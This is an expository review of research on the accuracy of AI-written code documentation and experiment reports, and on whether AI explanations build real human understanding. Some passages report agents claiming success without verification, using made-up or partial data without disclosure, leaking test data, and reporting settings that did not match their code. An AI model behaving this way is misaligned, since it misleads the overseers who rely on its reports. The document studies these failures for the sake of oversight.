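Bae, Lee and colleagues also ran several documentation tools on 20 Python repositories. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged what share of the claims in each tool's pages the code supported. A range in the table means the researchers ran the tool with two language models.

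| Tool | Pages | Claims supported by the code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWiki (commercial) | 404 | 81.5% |
| Claude Code (one README per repository) | 20 | 84.5% |
| CodeWiki | 80 | 84.7–90.6% |
| DocAgent | 3,198 | 89.8–90.0% |
| RepoAgent | 3,650 | 89.8–91.0% |
| MemDocAgent | 3,323 | 96.8–98.3% |

At Claude Code's rate, a README with 30 claims would contain four or five that the code doesn't support. MemDocAgent, the researchers' own tool, compares each new page with earlier pages on related code and revises the new page if they conflict. The other differences between tools are harder to interpret, because DocAgent and RepoAgent describe individual functions and classes, while a README describes a whole project.

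The judge also makes errors. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human scores on summaries of 2,055 Python and Java functions, each with at least one planted error. A simple LLM judge's scores correlated at about 0.4 with the human scores. The best method, which also gave the judge the code that each function depends on, reached about 0.5. Some of the unsupported claims in the table may therefore be false alarms. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), LLM judges rejected correct code most often because they falsely identified a faulty statement or a missing feature.

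*ReFEree* also breaks down the errors that models make without prompting. Three people reviewed 300 summaries by three older models. Of the errors they found, 35% were about what the code does, 33% were irrelevant or unverifiable context (such as a supposed purpose), 15% were about data types and 14% were about names. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many summaries were wrong.

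CodeWiki's own benchmark measures completeness, using LLM judges to check whether generated documentation covers the points in a project's official documentation. CodeWiki averaged 68.8%, compared with 64.1% for DeepWiki, and its scores ranged from 42% to 83% across seven projects. A page could score well on this test and still contain many false statements.

Omissions may be more common than inventions. For *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), Nirujan, Patil and colleagues had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports and told it not to invent anything. Three of the researchers labelled 12.3% of the results as fabricated and 47.9% as incomplete. The study tested bug reports rather than code, but the batch-size example also began with an omission, which the merging step turned into a false number.

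None of these studies tested training pipelines specifically. The 20 Python repositories came from a benchmark of general software, so the error rates may not carry over to training code. Training code could be harder to summarise because of overrides, or easier because many training scripts look alike. It could also be harder because leading AI companies keep most of their training code private. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that models are more likely to make things up about private codebases, which they have seen little of in training.

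### Mismatches between papers and code

Research on mismatches between papers and code is closer to training pipelines, because most of the real cases come from machine learning. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches in 72 papers, drawing on GitHub discussions and published attempts to reproduce results. In one, the paper scales and shifts a layer's output by learned amounts, but the code first squeezes both amounts into the range 0 to 1. GPT-5 planted another 543 mismatches in other repositories. The researchers then gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list any mismatches.

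The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches between papers and their code. Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper didn't mention, and they found fewer mismatches when the paper and code were long. On 20 papers with 129 known mismatches, 88% of GPT-5's reports were correct, but it found only 51% of the mismatches. If a model finds no mismatches, that is therefore weak evidence that a paper matches its code.

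Newer systems do better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same 92 cases, and it found 58.7% of them on its own. Their team of agents, using the same model, found 80.4%, missing 18 cases, and 93.7% of its reports were correct. Some agents start from the paper and look for the matching code, while others start from the code and look for a description in the paper. The second approach is meant to catch details that the paper omits, and the team's gains were largest for those omissions.

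These figures measure how well models detect mismatches, not how many papers contain them. They also leave out the kind of error in the batch-size example, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't count a difference in default settings as a mismatch if the user can get the paper's value through a configuration file or a command. That rule makes sense for deciding whether code can reproduce a paper, but a summary of a particular run needs to give the values that run used.

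### Agents' reports on their own experiments

An agent that trains a model and then writes about it has access to everything it did, but its report can still be wrong. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI scientist systems, which run experiments and write them up as papers. The systems had to train models to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so accuracy could not legitimately go much above 80% or 70%.

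One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up a dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. The other system, Agent Laboratory, used partial or made-up data in two of 20 runs and didn't disclose this in either case.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect four problems in such projects: a poor choice of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misuse of metrics, and choosing which results to report after seeing the test scores. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. They planted some of the rarer problems by hand.

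| Gemini 2.5 Flash was given | Accuracy | Problems detected | Clean projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped a lot, but the false alarms would be a problem in practice. If one project in ten had a given problem, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have it.

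*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how often such reports are wrong. It audits projects by AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on published AI models. Of AutoSOTA's 188 projects, 96 had enough material to check. Claude models suggested possible mismatches between report and code, and three of the researchers checked these suggestions. They confirmed at least one problem in 28 of the 96 projects (29%). In ten, the method in the code differed substantially from the one in the report, and in seven, test data or labels had leaked into development. In four, the code either lacked a reported setting or fixed it at an arbitrary value. The 29% may not apply to the other 92 projects.

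Failure rates were much higher in the benchmark Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in the computational and physical sciences. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check by GPT-6 Astra, and 11 of those were by an agent built on the same model. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many of the 30 papers as GPT-6 Astra had, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

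Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from these papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The same happened in the batch-size example, where the 4 accumulation steps came from a real file but not from the run.

Requiring evidence before an agent can report success may help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none of the results had been verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed once the system enforced verification.

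### Checking a summary

Four kinds of check are available, and they would give different results for the claim that the batch size was 512:

| Check | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Link from the claim to a line of code | No, if the link leads to `base.yaml`, which does say 4 steps |
| Logged run settings | Yes, if the log records the values after all overrides |
| Test generated from the summary | Only if the test goes through the launch script |
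| Re-running the training | Only if someone compares the batch size as well as the final score |

Links make claims quicker to verify, and a program can check some of them. *DocAgent* (2025) measures the share of functions, classes and other code elements named in the documentation that exist in the repository. This check would catch an invented function but not a real setting taken from the wrong place. Searching for numbers has the same weakness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking whether a number appeared anywhere in an agent's files accepted 87–95% of misattributed numbers.

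Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It then tries slightly different numbers to check that the match isn't a coincidence. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only 23% of the numbers overall, and most of the rest were also correct, so the lack of certification is only weak evidence that a number is wrong.

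A link between documentation and code also needs a good explanation of what the code does. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), over 97% of the models' explanations were at least partly right, but only 54.8% of the best model's explanations were fully right on one project and 71.1% on another. The models often left out important details, such as the fact that a function returns its results in pages. Writing that the launch script uses `base.yaml` without mentioning the override is the same kind of error.

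Logged settings are the most direct check on a claim about a run. In the example, the log would show 8 examples per device, 8 accumulation steps and 16 devices. A log that copies the configuration file would repeat the error, but a reader could still find it by checking the progress records. If those records show 2,048,000 examples after 2,000 updates, the batch size must have been 1,024.

A test generated from the summary lets a program check one of the summary's claims. A good test would start the launch script, stop before training and compare the batch size with 512. A test that only loaded `base.yaml` and multiplied its batch size by 16 devices would pass despite the error, because it would repeat the summary's mistake.

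A broader version of this test is to have a model rebuild the code from the documentation. In the study of 20 repositories, Bae and colleagues deleted the contents of 564 functions, had models rewrite them from the documentation, and ran the projects' existing tests. With one version of MemDocAgent's pages, 46% of the functions passed on the first attempt. The failures could have come from either the documentation or the model that rewrote the code. This method exposes omissions well, such as a class attribute that *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found missing from pages by a tool called OpenWiki. It probably wouldn't catch the batch-size error, since a rebuilt training loop would run equally well with 4 or 8 accumulation steps.

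Re-running the experiment tests whether the code produces the reported results, but not whether the description of the code is right. Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported scores of 33 projects, and eight still had mismatches between report and code. Re-running is also often impossible. Of the 92 projects they excluded, 79 lacked a dataset or a saved model. In another project, the file that should have contained the saved model was a web page. Repeating a whole training run can be very expensive, although running a few updates would be enough to find the batch size.

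An AI agent can do several of these checks together, but its verdicts need checking too. Shen and colleagues built an auditing tool that both reads and runs the code. It correctly classified 78% of the 96 projects as having or not having a mismatch, compared with the 71% it would have scored by calling every project clean. Its reported scores imply that it flagged 39 projects, 23 of them correctly. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same underlying model, flagged 66 projects, 19 of them correctly. That is 29%, the same as the share of mismatches among all 96 projects, so a project flagged by Codex was no more likely to have a mismatch than one picked at random.

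### What the code leaves out

An accurate summary of code may not show whether the code does what its developers wanted. In one task from *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, OpenWiki's pages accurately described a program whose behaviour depended on the order of some of its steps. The task required the order not to matter, so a coding agent that relied on the pages reproduced the fault. An accurate summary of a training pipeline might likewise present an accidental data filter as a design choice.

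A missing reason for a change can also cause trouble. Suppose an old version of a configuration file lists six datasets and the current version lists five. The repository's history shows when someone removed the sixth, but the reason might have been its licence, its quality or an overlap with the test data. If it was the overlap, earlier test scores may have been too high, which matters to anyone comparing the two versions. If no comment or note in the history gives the reason, the summary should list it as unknown.

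## What people understand after reading AI-written explanations

Suppose a model card leaves blank the reason for removing a dataset. A reader who needs the reason will ask someone. If an explainer model fills the blank with "removed to improve data quality", the reader probably won't ask. That explanation might be true, but if nobody in the company knows the reason, filling the blank removes the only sign that they don't. This could happen often, since MCGenie filled many sections on data preprocessing that people had left blank.

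Several different problems can lie behind a blank:

| Who doesn't know | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | An engineer remembers why the team removed the dataset, but a new colleague doesn't | Ask the engineer |
| Anyone in the organisation | An AI agent removed the dataset, and the person who approved the change never read it | Search the agent's logs, or train with and without the dataset |
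| Anyone anywhere | Nobody has worked out what a particular feature does in the model | Research |

AI-written text can teach readers what the engineer already knows. It can also help an organisation recover knowledge its staff have forgotten, but only if a record survives. If nobody knows the answer, an AI-written description is at best a new finding that needs testing, though it can look the same as the text in the other two cases.

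There are signs that AI companies increasingly rely on AI work that their staff may not understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the results. The paper points out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. But neither the quote nor the percentage measures how much the staff understood.

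### Longer explanations, more confident readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge by the explanations.

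In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

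These explanations were about subjects like physics and history, not AI systems. The researchers also chose many questions that were hard for the models, so the extra confidence was more misplaced than it would be with a more accurate model. Still, people reading a model card also often have to judge its claims from the text alone.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a modified version of the question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing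 the question twice.

Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but a persuasive, irrelevant detail could mislead readers. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

LLM judges gained much more from the explanations than people did. On average, the stronger judge's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31. Part of this may be because the judges could decline to guess when they had too little information. On the questions that people also answered, an LLM judge's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a language model may therefore help a person little.

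### Can people use descriptions of a model's internals?

In most tests of neuron and feature labels on people, participants only predict when the neuron or feature is active. Boggust and colleagues' study of formal labels used this task, as did *C²R* (2026), in which three people predicted the activations of 30 SAE features. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, so language models may be good substitutes for people on this narrower task.

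Such studies tend to be small because they take a lot of time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people studied two units of an image SAE. For each unit, they looked at pictures that activated it, described what the pictures had in common, and then predicted the unit's activations on other pictures. They took 25 minutes on average to do both units. At that pace, one person would need more than 200 hours for 1,000 units.

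*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann and Borowski, 2021) tested whether people could predict which of two patches in a picture would change a unit's activation more when covered. People got 60% right without help and 68% right with artificial images designed to activate the unit strongly. Simpler visual aids worked about as well. The experiment used pictures instead of text, and people predicted the activation of one unit, not the model's output.

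Participants in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) came closer to studying a model's behaviour. They spent 30 minutes searching the SAE features of a model that sorts news articles for features associated with its mistakes. Letting them explore freely was a good way to study how people use the tool, but it was a poor test of whether the tool helps them predict the model.

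*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether *concept-based explanations*, a family that includes SAE features, help readers predict a model's outputs. Poché and colleagues knew of no earlier test of this. They used language models as the readers because a large study of people would have cost too much, and they noted that this doesn't replace studies with real people.

A follow-up study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that language models used as substitute readers often had little need for the explanations. The models predicted the outputs of several text classifiers, including one that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. An explanation from one method linked "dentist" to words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", while an explanation from another linked it to words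 like "Scholarship" and "Professor". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

The likely reason is that the language models mostly did the classification task themselves. On several datasets they scored above 0.7 with no explanations or examples. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score only 0.5. To score 0.7, the language models must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

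The researchers also replaced the names of the professions with labels like "Class_0". The explanation that scored best only revealed the hidden names and did not describe how the classifier works.

It is therefore still unclear whether AI-written labels help people predict what a model will do. In the closest evidence, which tested Claude Opus 4.8 rather than people, NLAs, activation oracles and SAE labels did not significantly improve its predictions of how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

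A good experiment would give one group the correct labels for a model's features, a second group labels taken from other features, and a third group no labels. Everyone would then predict the model's outputs, including many cases where it makes a surprising mistake, and rate their confidence. If the wrong labels raised confidence as much as the correct ones, the added confidence would not be a sign of understanding.

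### Learning with an AI assistant

The evidence is better on whether people understand code that an AI helped them write. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial carried out as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. In the trial, 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, worked on two tasks with it. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

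The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. The score gap was largest for debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI had met more errors and fixed them on their own. It was smallest for questions about reading code.

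Quiz scores varied with how developers used the assistant. Four developers who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Two others who had it write the code and then asked questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference could come from the people rather than their methods.

The developers who had the assistant also reported learning less than the others did. They seem to have noticed that they understood less, which suggests that AI help doesn't always create an illusion of understanding.

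*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern among students. Right after a programming session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Students who can't recall any of their code will probably struggle to explain it, although remembering a line isn't the same as understanding the program.

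Other trials had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on later tests without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write for them lost their gains when their access ended. The review also describes trials with 1,222 people in total, in which AI help harmed later performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

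Explanations can therefore teach people something, at least when people ask for them and the explanations are right. An assistant can learn about a library like Trio from its public documentation, but a company's private training pipeline has no public documentation, and nobody has written a manual for the features of a new model. When an explanation is wrong, people who study it carefully will learn the error, such as an incorrect batch size in a model card.

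### Twice as much code to review

Organisations also rely on code review to spread knowledge, since it means at least one other person has read a change before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted *pull requests*, or proposed changes to the code.

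Output per developer doubled. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

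The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because there were also 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. By the same calculation, the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose by about two-thirds.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But they didn't measure whether anyone understood the code, and they leave open how much a person needs to understand before it is released. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may not have read it, and a working program can remain in use for years after the last person who understood it has left.

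### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, make a more general argument about science. They think researchers find AI tools attractive because the tools promise to make them more productive and to overcome human weaknesses such as bias. But the tools can also exploit the limits of human thinking, so that scientists believe they understand more than they do. Messeri and Crockett describe several such illusions, and all of them could affect people who read about AI systems:

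- **Depth**: people mistake knowledge in the tool for their own. Someone who reads "legal clauses" beside a neuron may feel that they know what the neuron does, even though they couldn't predict its effect on the output.
- **Breadth**: people mistake what the tool can study for everything worth studying. Tests of feature labels mostly check which inputs activate a feature, so researchers can easily overlook its effect on the output.
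- **Objectivity**: people assume that the tool has no point of view. A generated list of intended users may look neutral even when it comes from the examples in a template.

Messeri and Crockett also warn of *monocultures*, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest and make science more vulnerable to error. If two or three explainer models wrote most AI documentation, it could have the same problem, because the models would often make the same mistakes.

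The paper presents an argument, not an experiment. The results from Steyvers and colleagues and from Hong and Roth fit that argument well, because in both studies confidence rose while accuracy hardly changed. The developers who knew they had learned less are evidence against a strong version of the argument.

One reply is that science has always relied on knowledge that no single person holds. A biologist doesn't need to know how to make a microscope, because other people do. This is a good answer when other people understand what the reader doesn't, but it fails when an AI agent made a change that nobody read, because there is no one to ask.

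Agents' accounts of their own work aren't yet reliable enough for people to ask an agent questions and trust its answers as they would a colleague's, as the audit of AutoSOTA's projects showed.

Another reply is that **a guess labelled as one can be better than no description**. Steyvers and colleagues found some support for this. When the wording of an explanation ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

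Labeling guesses only works if the explainer model's confidence is informative, and it wasn't always informative when NVIDIA's toolkit had no documentation to read. The label also has to stay with the guess. If someone copies "probably removed for licensing reasons" into a slide without the "probably", the next reader will take it as fact.

People also defend AI-written descriptions as hypotheses to test. This defense is convincing when somebody tests the description before anyone relies on it, as when Claude tested its first idea about an attention head and dropped it. It is less convincing for millions of feature labels that nobody will ever test one by one, especially if other systems build on them.

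### Keeping the gaps visible

The simplest practice is to mark each blank and give the reason for it. Readers who see "not in the repository" know to ask the developers. Those who see "the data team doesn't know" learn that asking again won't help, and those who see "no known method" learn that they would have to do research. Generators can do part of this, though NVIDIA's toolkit missed about half of the gaps it should have marked. An explainer model that is given only the files also has no access to what the data team remembers, so a person has to fill in that part.

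Citing a source for each claim makes errors easier to find, but only if someone checks the citations. Many of the errors in MCGenie's cards were claims that the cited source didn't support.

A company can also quiz the person responsible for a document. For example, a manager could ask the engineer who approved a model card to explain, without looking at it, why the team removed one of the datasets. If the engineer knows only what the card says, the company has found a gap in the engineer's understanding that wasn't visible from the card.

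Such checks need not slow people down much. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), one group of novice programmers had to get through an "Explanation Gate", which made them stop and think about the AI's code. Their programs scored 89.1% for how well they worked, compared with 92.4% for people who used AI freely and 65.2% for those who worked by hand. The difference between the two AI groups wasn't significant, but these scores don't measure how well people understood the code.

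Bodkin and colleagues propose a more formal version of the quiz, called a **comprehension audit**. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting of up to about 90 minutes at short notice. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

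The auditors assess what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it learned for the meeting. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone can answer each important one. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the problem is fixed.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they take a sample. If a share $f$ of all work would fail, the probability that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

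$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Finding one failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. If four of 17 audits failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 50%.

Comprehension audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might help even if none takes place. Teams might also just memorise the AI-written documentation. The auditors' follow-up questions are meant to expose rehearsed answers, but a trial would need to test whether they do, perhaps by including some teams that had only read the documentation and checking whether the auditors failed them.

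The audits also don't require anyone to explain the model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. That is reasonable, because no team could pass otherwise, but it means the audits can't check feature labels or descriptions of activations. Checking those requires experiments on the model itself, especially since an explainer model could misdescribe a system on purpose.
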